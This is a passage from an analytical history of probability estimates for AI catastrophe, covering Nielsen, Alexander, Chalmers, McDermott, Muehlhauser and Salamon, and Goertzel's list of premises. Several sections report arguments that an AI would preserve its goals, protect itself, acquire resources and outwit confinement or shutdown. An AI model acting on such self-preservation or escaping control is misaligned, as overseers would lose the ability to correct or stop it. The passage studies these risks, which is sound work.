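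Another reader, in a LessWrong discussion of donations to the institute, gave a confidence for each stage but did not multiply them. The reader was 85% to 99% confident that people could build human-level AI within a century, depending on the exact definition, and gave it less than a 15% to 50% chance within 30 years. The reader expected more than 99% of such AIs to be unable to improve themselves significantly, and more than 99% of those that could to be unfriendly. The reader had no idea whether the institute could influence any of this.

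That first 99% is the share of AIs that can't improve themselves. Multiplying it into the chain as a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion would be a mistake, because one exception could be enough. If each AI design independently had a 1% chance of being able to improve itself, the chance of at least one exception would be 63% among 100 designs and over 99% among 500. The reader saw this, and said the important question was whether there would be zero exceptions or one.

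### Criticism and Salamon's answer

The New Atlantis found the closing talk anticlimactic and the value it placed on the work especially silly. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* was much kinder. Its author, who had worked on similar theory in the 1990s, praised it as a talk about how much time to spend deciding what to think about. That description is closer to the talk's title and explains why Salamon gave a figure for half a day as well as for money.

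On LessWrong, one critic called an 80% chance that AI will kill us "entirely devoid of content" and argued that people can fool themselves more easily with a long chain of reasoning than with a simple comparison to similar cases. The critic had a point about the inputs, since the accounts of the talk give almost no evidence for any of the four. When the figure of eight lives per dollar came up in a discussion of the institute's 2011 fundraising drive, one reader said that a rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. Another reader, Peter Wildeford, promised to look into the figure and to give the institute his money if it was true.

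The argument started again in 2013, after the critic Alexander Kruel published the figure as an estimate for donations to MIRI. A defender objected that Salamon had valued a good outcome from AI in general, and that MIRI worked on only one route to it. Others answered that she had shown a slide with the figure per $100 of funding. Muehlhauser complained that Kruel had left out her warning not to trust the calculation too much. But Muehlhauser disagreed with her next claim, that "the bargain seems robust" because even a slower takeoff would lower the result by only about a factor of ten.

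Salamon had been right in one sense, because the stakes are so large that dividing eight lives per dollar by ten still leaves a remarkable bargain. But the inputs could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Salamon agreed with Muehlhauser, writing that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation could achieve was lower, "though still high", and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

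## Michael Nielsen's range of reasonable probabilities (2011)

Salamon gave one figure for each stage and hardly any evidence for it. In January 2011 Michael Nielsen, a physicist outside the institute who had co-written the standard textbook on quantum computing, tried a less ambitious calculation in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011). He set out the lowest and highest probabilities a reasonable person could give each stage, without giving his own estimates, and multiplied the low ends together and the high ends together.

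Nielsen took his three stages from a 1993 essay by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition, into what Vinge called the "post-human era". C is the Singularity.

If C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A, the chain rule gives:

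P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

| | Full range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Lowest product | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 |
| Highest product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |

The full range therefore runs from 0.2%, or 1 in 500, to just over 70%, and the moderate one from about 1% to about 50%. Reaching either end of the full range requires taking the most extreme permitted view of all three stages. The midpoints of the full ranges (50%, 50% and 55%) multiply to about 14%, but Nielsen did not offer that or any other figure as his own estimate. He was struck by the bottom of the range because even someone who doubted every stage as much as he thought reasonable would get a probability too large to dismiss.

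The result depends on what C means. A commenter pointed out that the continents would still be recognisable, and Nielsen agreed that the wording was too vague. He later explained that C meant humans losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth. If B has happened, they have already lost that place, so on this reading P(C|B) is close to 1 and the full range becomes roughly 1% to 81%.

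Another commenter doubted that C requires B. Robin Hanson had predicted large changes merely from human-level minds that can be copied and sped up like any other software. If the commenter was right, Nielsen's product leaves out that route and is too low.

Nielsen's estimate is also not a probability of catastrophe, since a post-human world could be very good. To estimate that probability, a forecaster would have to add stages for unfriendly goals and for nobody correcting them in time. One commenter covered both with a single extra stage, guessing a 1% to 50% chance that the Singularity would wipe out most life on Earth. Multiplying this by Nielsen's moderate range gives 0.01% to 25%.

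Nielsen did not supply the missing figures when he returned to the subject. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he took the risk seriously but called "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He had the same complaint about asking how long human-level AI will take, a question close to the first stage of his own chain. In *Which Future?* (2026), he again gave no number. He now saw an AI that escapes control as a special case of a wider danger, that superintelligence will speed up the discovery of technologies that are easy to make and hard to defend against. People could misuse those technologies even if the AI did exactly as they asked, so a chain with a stage for unfriendly goals would leave out much of what worried him.

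### Why a very low figure needs a defence

Nielsen's argument for the ranges starts from how little anyone understood about intelligence. He thought that anyone who gave a stage a very low probability was claiming to know a good deal about why it wouldn't happen. He could imagine a sceptic giving human-level AI 20%, but he would have had a hard time taking 1% seriously, because it would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with what computers do, and he believed nobody had one. Roger Penrose had suggested that intelligence might depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen thought even Penrose would admit the reasoning was speculative.

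He rejected 99% for much the same reason. Some unknown physical effect might be essential and extraordinarily hard to engineer, and he saw at least a few per cent chance that civilisation would suffer a major setback within the century.

Nielsen supported this with research on overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. A LessWrong reader asked why 1% should count as more confident than 10%, since a person can be unsure of either figure. Another answered that the confidence is about whether the event will happen, so someone who says 1% is 99% sure that it won't.

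One danger of the argument is that ignorance could justify a non-negligible probability for anything, and a commenter gave the example of teacups in the sky. Nielsen replied that we know enough about some strange claims to give them a very low probability. A teapot in orbit around Saturn would have had to travel on one of a handful of spacecraft, all built to tight weight limits, without anyone noticing the extra mass. He thought sceptics about AI had no comparable reason for a very low probability, so it was up to them to produce one.

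In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that an absence of counterarguments counts for less the further ahead we look. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the 21st century that didn't now seem mostly quaint. Nielsen's horizon of 100 years is long enough for this objection to matter, but it also applies to the forecast that there will be no human-level AI for a century.

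The argument is weakest on where to set the limits. Nielsen accepted 10% and rejected 1%, but said little about the figures in between. If the minimum for both A and B were 5%, the lowest overall probability would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. One commenter thought our ignorance made any probability from one in a billion upwards defensible. That goes too far, because someone who believed one in a billion should be willing to bet at those odds, and ignorance is a poor reason to make such a bet.

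Nielsen gives no argument in the essay for the 20% floor on P(C|B), but he explained in the comments that he had in mind sceptics who expect superintelligent machines to take no interest in us, or who think that theoretical discoveries are not what civilisation mainly lacks. He didn't find either view especially compelling. When a reader proposed a floor of 50%, which would raise the bottom of the full range to 0.5%, he said he wouldn't quibble much.

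### Does splitting a stage change the answer?

The longest exchange in the comments began with an anonymous jibe. If all reasonable probabilities lie between 1/5 and 4/5, the commenter wrote, then the product of three must lie between (1/5)³ and (4/5)³. Nielsen replied that he believed no such thing about probabilities in general. A second anonymous reader took up the point and suggested another stage between B and C, that the new intelligences care about humanity and the physical world at all, and don't simply disappear into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen called this stage B′ and answered that adding it would change nothing. If C requires B′, then

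P(C|B) = P(C|B′) × P(B′|B)

so the two new figures have to multiply to the old one.

The reader accepted the equation but pointed out that Nielsen gave every stage much the same cautious range. As a single stage, P(C|B) ran from 0.2 to 0.9. If it is split into P(B′|B) and P(C|B′), and each gets the same range, their product runs from 0.04 to 0.81. Splitting the stage lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of five without any new information about AI.

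Nielsen is right that splitting a stage leaves its probability unchanged, but the reader is right that giving each part the same range as the whole changes it. To keep the product at 0.2 to 0.9, two equally likely parts would need ranges of about 0.45 to 0.95 each. The reader similarly calculated that if P(A) is at least 0.1 and A consists of three equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of at least 0.46. A sceptic who gives a whole stage the lowest probability Nielsen allows therefore can't give all of its parts probabilities nearly that low.

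The problem already affects the original three stages. If someone had asked Nielsen for a reasonable range for the Singularity as a single event that nobody understands well, his reasoning about A and B would seem to give a floor of about 10% for that too. Dividing it into three stages lowered the floor to 0.2%.

Nielsen's best reply to the sceptic was to work out what a longer chain would imply. If somebody builds human-level AI and four further conditions, each with a 50% chance, must hold before it runs freely, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 16. The sceptic is therefore claiming about a 94% chance that the AI stays contained. Nielsen knew of virtually no important technology that had stayed contained for long, so he concluded that a sceptic who got this result should raise the four figures.

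The reader responded with a list of nine stages, including that the hardware had to become powerful enough, that someone with access to it needed permission and a motive to run the right software, and that nobody could switch the machine off too early. The reader considered one stage more likely than the rest. If each of the other eight had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, their product would be between one in a hundred million and 43%. Nielsen picked out four of the stages, which led from a workable design to a machine with human-level intelligence. At the sceptic's figures, the chance of getting from the design to the machine was below 1%, and Nielsen didn't believe anyone reasonable could defend that. The reader replied that people had been saying the same about Nielsen's essay.

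They argued for several more comments, sometimes misunderstanding each other, and ended politely. Both had in effect accepted that a cautious estimate for each stage is safe only if the forecaster also checks what several stages imply together. Nielsen had tried splitting A in various ways and couldn't get far below 0.1 without an implausible assumption somewhere, though he admitted that he hadn't spent long on it and someone else might succeed. He did not report trying to combine stages instead. His lowest estimates for B and C imply only a 2% chance that human-level AI leads to a post-human world, which he might have found as hard to take seriously as 1% for A.

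Another commenter doubted that people could do this consistently. The commenter argued that people avoid extreme figures and that each added stage can distort the total further, so it would be better to ask for the final probability directly. The makers of The Uncertain Future had recommended doing both and comparing the results. This would have shown whether Nielsen's sceptic, who arrived at 0.2% by multiplying, really believed that figure.

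### The response on LessWrong

One LessWrong reader accepted the three stages and gave a probability for each. Assuming that civilisation doesn't collapse, the reader gave human-level AI a 70% chance. The reader put P(B|A) at 20% if AI had five years to become a thousand times more intelligent than people, and at 80% if it had thirty. P(C|B) was under 10%, even with fifty years for the transformation. Multiplied together, these give less than 1.4% for the five-year version and less than 5.6% for the thirty-year version.

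The reader defended the last figure, which is below Nielsen's floor of 20%, by arguing that other technologies had already surpassed human abilities a thousandfold without rapidly making the world unrecognisable. The reader added that a thousand or so people together could do most of what an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a person could do. Nielsen had asked sceptics for this kind of defence, although this one isn't very strong. Someone replied that a thousand chimpanzees can't do the intellectual work of one educated human.

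Another reader withdrew their earlier estimates as "vastly overconfident" and accepted 10% as a lower bound for rapid self-improvement. The reader thought even a 0.2% probability justified donating to the Singularity Institute. That conclusion doesn't follow from the essay, because 0.2% is a probability of the Singularity, not of a catastrophe that a donation would prevent.

### Scott Alexander's calculation (2015)

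Four years later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument against much smaller numbers. His Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written that a $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk from AI by either of two tiny amounts, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander counted the zeroes and got 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶. He thought nobody should ever use the second number. For comparison, he imagined a researcher who has won the lottery twice in a row and is then hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in quick succession, just as a presidential election between two named candidates ends in a tie. He multiplied the chances of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times as likely as 10⁻⁶⁶.

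The following week, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander disputed a less absurd figure, a commenter's estimate that the chance of human-level AI this century was "maybe 1 in a million or less". He cited experiments in which people who claimed only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about a trivia question were wrong 5% of the time. He wrote that a person would have to fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology, and make at most one mistake, to justify that much confidence about AI.

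He contrasted this with an expert survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported in full after a short version in 2014. By Alexander's account, a sample of the most-cited AI researchers gave these figures:

- human-level AI within a century: over 70%
- superintelligence, given human-level AI: 50%
- existential catastrophe, given human-level AI: 10%

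Alexander multiplied all three probabilities and got "a couple percent", which he later gave as 4%. The exact product is 3.5%. Unlike Nielsen's chain, this one extends to catastrophe, but it counts the possibility that superintelligence never follows human-level AI twice. The 10% is conditional on human-level AI, so it already allows for that possibility, and multiplying by 50% counts it again. His stated figures should give 70% × 10%, or 7%. If only a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence must be 20%, and 70% × 50% × 20% is also 7%.

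The last input also depends on which experts one asks. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), Alexander summarised the same survey and gave about 7% for technical AI researchers and about 20% for people in fields such as the philosophy of AI. Even the lowest of these results is tens of thousands of times higher than the commenter's estimate.

Alexander went further than Nielsen in explaining when a tiny probability is acceptable. We can give a lottery ticket less than one chance in a million because we know roughly how many tickets there are and that only one will win. But about 150 million Americans were eligible to be president, and it would have been silly to use the same reasoning to give Hillary Clinton a 1 in 150 million chance of winning the next election. To accept a tiny probability from a model, a forecaster also has to be nearly certain that it is the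 right model.

Alexander also used short chains to show how much a tiny estimate rules out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rat's brain already contains most of what intelligence needs, so that the rest is a matter of scale, and a 10% chance that researchers can build rat-level AI this century. That route alone gives human-level AI a 1% chance. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million has to reject this route almost completely, along with every other route, including any they have never thought of. Alexander's own probability for superintelligence by 2115 was 25%, which he printed in a simple cipher next to the question.

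## Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon: stages argued one by one (2010–2012)

Nielsen asked sceptics to justify very low probabilities, but he said little about why the stages should follow from one another. The philosopher David Chalmers had addressed that question a year earlier in *The Singularity* (2010), a paper that grew out of a talk at the same 2009 summit where Salamon spoke. He set out the case for superintelligence as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon published the institute's fullest version of the argument, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", as a chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. Their argument continues past superintelligence, where Chalmers had stopped, to catastrophe. Both texts argue for their stages at length but attach very few numbers to them.

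### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly reordered wording, the argument is:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
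2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers deliberately set loose time limits, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 in an early essay that he later disowned, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

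A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest could do this. Chalmers did not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, since that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. For example, a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

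Chalmers gave one rough probability, a credence of "somewhere over one-half" in human-level AI before 2100, and he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. His first premise allows more time and sets defeaters aside, so it should be more probable than that. He argued for the steps to AI+ and AI++ but gave no figures for them. To get a probability of superintelligence, a forecaster would also have to multiply by the chance that no defeater occurs. Chalmers wrote only that defeaters were far from certain, and that the most likely kind was people or machines not wanting to continue.

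Chalmers's list of defeaters includes disasters caused by AI itself. If a machine no more intelligent than humans wrecked civilisation, AI++ would become less likely, even though this is the kind of event the institute feared. A chain that reaches catastrophe only through AI++ therefore omits disasters caused by less capable AI.

### The grounds for each premise

The main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the emulation will be AI. Chalmers made the premise weak enough to avoid several familiar objections. If Penrose was right that thought depends on unusual quantum processes, engineers could build a machine that used them. And since Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, it did not matter whether the machine was conscious or understood anything. Searle's objection,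 which The Uncertain Future had turned into a 5% chance that AI is possible, therefore does not make this premise less likely. The remaining opponents believed that nonphysical processes drive behaviour and that no machine could copy them. Chalmers saw little evidence for this view but did not regard the matter as settled.

He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligent life might be an extraordinary fluke. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live where it did, so our existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's 2012 response to 26 commentaries, gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He also put rough dates on brain emulation: this century to simulate cells and their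 connections, another for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these assumptions conservative, but they imply a date of about 2300. His credence of over one-half by 2100 must therefore rest on faster progress or on other routes to AI.

For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers argued that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Almost every program so far has had room for improvement, and he expected the same of learning algorithms and artificial evolution. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but the method is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy of the same brain.

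Chalmers's best argument that there will be AI relies on brain emulation, the kind of AI for which the step to AI+ is hardest to defend. A forecaster who expects emulation to come first should give that step a lower probability, or at least more time, than one who expects machine learning to produce AI first. Chalmers saw this difficulty and answered that emulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method.

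The step to AI++ is a more careful version of Good's argument. Suppose that the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creators, and that each generation can build a successor δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. Chalmers used a hundredfold increase as an example threshold for superintelligence. If δ is 1.1, reaching it takes 49 generations.

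The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis could fail, since a 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were. In the terms Yudkowsky later borrowed from nuclear reactors, k would be one half and the reaction would die away.

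Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because it doesn't show that a machine 10% cleverer than its maker can add another 10%. In 2012 Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

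A machine's skill at programming could explode without a matching rise in its ability to do science, wage war or take over the world. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he called the extent of this an open question. That question matters more for an estimate of catastrophe than for his own conclusion, because people might be able to stop a machine that was superb at programming and mediocre at everything else.

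Chalmers named the end of the human race as a possible danger of an intelligence explosion, and the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits. He declined to say whether an explosion would be good or bad overall, and he did not estimate the chance of catastrophe.

Chalmers hoped that numbering his premises would force opponents to be specific, and it partly did. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those, including one by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, dealt with his arguments in detail.

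### McDermott's objection to extendible methods

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) attacked the step from AI+ to AI++ and, by Chalmers's account, saw little reason to think that AI++ is possible. The full title of *Theorem (informal statement)*, a manuscript from the same year, states that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. This result casts doubt on the earlier step from AI to AI+.

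P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that no such method exists. If McDermott's result applies to AI, they should also believe that extendible methods do not exist, and Chalmers loses his main support for the step from AI to AI+.

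Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in a footnote to their chapter. They said McDermott's formal definition requires the program, at each step of improvement, to solve in polynomial time every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing from step to step. They agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but denied that an intelligence explosion requires this, since a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. This seems right, because people have no quick general method for NP-complete problems either, and some are still much better than others at designing things.

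McDermott had two other objections, which Chalmers answered himself. The first was that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from AI to AI+ needs only a small extension, and that his argument for AI++ does not rely on extendible methods, since he expected cleverer systems to keep finding new methods. The second was that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions fix a minimum size for each increase. This keeps the argument logically valid but does not show that increases of that size will happen, so McDermott's objection remains a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis.

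Chalmers also argued that even if intelligence stopped rising soon after AI+, speed and numbers could still make a system very capable. He imagined one that did in a second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

Philosophers have continued to argue about this stage. *Rebooting the Singularity* introduces a paper in which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer more recent sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments.

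### The institute's three claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims. They thought there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it was created, a good chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI far more intelligent than people. They also held that such an explosion could destroy everything we value if uncontrolled, but would be enormously beneficial if controlled. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already reconstructed the Singularity Institute's reasoning as a list of premises in 2010, but these claims came from the institute's own staff.

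Muehlhauser and Salamon define AI more strictly than Chalmers, requiring a machine to match or exceed people in virtually every area of interest rather than equal an average person. This makes the first stage less likely and the next one more likely, so a forecaster can't combine a figure for one stage from Chalmers with a figure for the next from Muehlhauser and Salamon without adjusting them.

#### Human-level AI before 2100

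Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that anyone's gut feeling about when AI will arrive was probably wrong. They argued that this uncertainty doesn't excuse people from making predictions, because someone who declines to fund safety research is already betting that AI is not near. They reviewed several forecasting methods and found none that had proved reliable over long periods. Few if any experts expected AI within five years, and many expected it by 2050 or 2100, but expert predictions are often little better than those of laypeople.

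One of the methods treats each year of AI research as a coin toss that decides whether AI arrives, without assuming how the coin is weighted. Researchers had been working on AI for 56 years, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If AI had a 90% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 failures in a row would be 10⁻⁵⁶. With a 10% chance each year it would be 0.3%, and with a 1% chance it would be 57%. The failures so far are therefore strong evidence against AI arriving next year.

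These failures are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that the record barely favours an expected wait of 2 million years over one of 200 years. In the same coin-flip model, AI has a 36% chance of arriving between 2012 and 2100 if the expected wait is 200 years, and about a 0.004% chance if it is 2 million years. The forecast for 2100 therefore depends almost entirely on what the forecaster believed before counting the failures.

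The chapter then lists things that could delay AI or bring it forward. Moore's law might end, the easy discoveries might run out, society might collapse, or people might decide not to build AI. But progress could also speed up, because better algorithms can replace hardware. In 2003 the program Deep Junior played chess at the level of the world champion with a hundredth of the computing power that IBM's Deep Blue had used in 1997. Larger datasets, progress in neuroscience and a growing number of scientists, whose published output had risen by a third between 2002 and 2007, could also help. Businesses would want cheap machine workers, and governments would want to build AI before their rivals did. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not estimate how many years any of these would add or subtract.

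They also cited two theoretical designs as difficult breakthroughs that researchers had already made. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an optimal learning agent, which no computer can run exactly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. An approximation to AIXI had learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, and Pac-Man. Schmidhuber thought the Gödel machine disproved Chalmers's claim that nobody was close to the right algorithms. Chalmers replied that the gap between the theory and working versions gave him pause, which is a fair reason not to raise a forecast for 2100 very much.

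The chapter comes closest to giving a figure for this stage in its conclusion about when AI will arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it misguided to be 90% confident either that AI would succeed in the coming century or that it would not arrive before the century ended. This puts the probability between about 10% and 90%, the range Nielsen had allowed for his first stage. They described it in words as "a significant probability" and added that the claim was reasonable but not scientific.

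Their range already allows for social collapse and for people choosing not to build AI, both of which Chalmers had set aside as defeaters. A forecaster who took a figure from that range and multiplied it by the chance of avoiding social collapse this century would count the risk of collapse twice.

#### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought humans were unlikely to be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, and more likely to be just the first creatures of their kind to evolve. They listed seven advantages that machines would have over humans.

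| Advantage | The reason for it |
|---|---|
| More computing resources | Evolution limited the brain to between 85 and 100 billion neurons, but a machine's "brain" could fill a warehouse |
| Faster signals | Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, and software can move to faster hardware |
| Longer calculations | The brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence |
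| Copying | A copy of an AI has all the skills and memories of the original |
| Editing | Developers can make precise, repeatable changes to a digital mind |
| Coordination | Copies that share a goal avoid many of the conflicts that hold back groups of people |
| Rationality | Developers can design a machine to have stable goals and carry out tedious plans |

They supported the first advantage by noting that human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35 in people. That correlation means brain size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ. The case for copying is much stronger, because it follows from the AI being software. If one AI became 10% better at earning money per dollar of hardware, its owners could replace all the others with copies of it.

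These advantages suggest that AI could far surpass people, but an intelligence explosion also needs a trigger. For this, Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on Salamon's 2009 point that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to build something more intelligent. They thought an explosion could happen in several ways and left open how fast it would be.

A footnote drawing on Hanson's work explains why the speed-up might come late. As long as people do part of the design work, the machines have to wait for them. In a simplified case where the machines' share takes no time, raising that share from 50% to 51% shortens the project by 2%, while raising it from 98% to 99% cuts the time in half.

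The chapter gives many figures for neurons and chess programs, but none for the "good chance" of this stage. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that the motive for self-improvement "may" start a feedback loop, and that a large population of such machines "may be able" to bring about a rapid transition.

#### Harm by default

The argument for the last claim begins with the idea that intelligence can serve any goal. Making an AI more intelligent makes it better at achieving its original goal, but gives it no reason to adopt a kinder one. It has a reason to keep its current goal, because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. For similar reasons, preserving itself and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The argument thus arrives at the scenario the institute described in 2010, in which an AI destroys people out of indifference.

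The builders would therefore have to give the AI goals that protect what people value, and Muehlhauser and Salamon saw several obstacles. Human preferences are complex and fragile, which may make them extremely hard to specify. Teaching them to an AI through reward and punishment may be no easier. A brain emulation or an evolved program might have no clear place to put a goal. Physical confinement and automatic shutdown would require people to outwit a machine more intelligent than they are. An "Oracle AI" that only answered questions might only delay the danger, because less careful teams would soon build their own machines.

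Muehlhauser and Salamon's conclusion varies in strength across the chapter. They first wrote that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction", later that self-improving AI "may be detrimental by default", and later still that superhuman AI and other technologies "may pose some risk of human extinction". The default is what happens if nobody solves the problem. Whether somebody solves it in time is a separate stage, and the chapter doesn't estimate its likelihood in numbers or words. In 2009 Salamon had put the chance of managing safeguards at 40%.

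### Words in place of numbers

As a made-up example, suppose that some readers take "substantial" or "good" to mean 20% and others take it to mean 80%. Both figures fit comfortably within the 10% to 90% that the chapter allows for human-level AI. The probability of getting human-level AI this century, followed by superintelligence, is then:

| | "Good" means 20% | "Good" means 80% |
|---|---|---|
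| "Substantial" means 20% | 4% | 16% |
| "Substantial" means 80% | 16% | 64% |

Two readers could agree with every sentence about these stages and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of sixteen. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would also need the probability that nobody controls the explosion and the probability that an uncontrolled explosion destroys what people value. If the cautious reader gives each of these 20% as well, and the other gives each 80%, their estimates are 0.16% and 41%, a factor of 256 apart. The possible disagreement may be even larger, because the claim that an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything we value is true at any probability above zero.

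People tend to judge whether a chance is substantial by what is at stake. They might go for a walk despite a 20% chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. When the subject is human extinction, "a substantial chance" could mean little more than a chance large enough to worry about. A reader who multiplies the probabilities to find out whether the danger deserves attention would then be using an estimate that already assumes it does.

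This does no harm for some decisions. Chalmers wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, and every figure in the table is above 1%. But someone deciding whether to stop AI research altogether, and give up the cures and wealth it might bring, would want to know whether the chance of catastrophe was nearer to 0.16% or 41%.

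## The Singularity Institute's argument as a list of premises (2010–2012)

Chalmers numbered his premises, but they led only to the arrival of superintelligence. Nobody at the institute had published a similar list that ended in catastrophe, and Ben Goertzel complained about this in October 2010. In 2008 the institute had helped fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build human-level AI, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there. He was still an adviser when people influenced by the institute began telling him, on his blog and by email, that OpenCog would kill everyone if it succeeded. One of them compared going ahead without being completely sure it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

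### Goertzel's reconstruction

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) used "Scary Idea" for the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. The claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still think catastrophe unlikely if they expected that nobody would build such an AI or that a proof of safety would come first.

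Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for the claim. He therefore assembled one from four ideas he had often heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly towards having little or no respect for them.
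3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He attached no numbers to these four points. The takeoff and the hostile result are successive steps in a chain, but the points about random minds and fragile values are reasons to expect the hostile result. Multiplying all four would therefore count the same doubts about the AI's goals more than once. The possibility that somebody corrects the machine appears only in the last few words about the takeoff.

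Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well or badly if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. He thought researchers would learn what the outcome depended on by building artificial toddlers and robot butlers and studying their ethics as well as their abilities, and would then decide whether to continue.

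He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Physicists might revise the laws that the proof assumed, nobody knew how to express "safety" as a precise goal, and he suspected that any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. These are good reasons to doubt the institute's remedy, but they don't reduce the danger. If AI without a proof is almost certain to kill everyone and a proof is impossible, then nobody can build AI safely.

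### The replies

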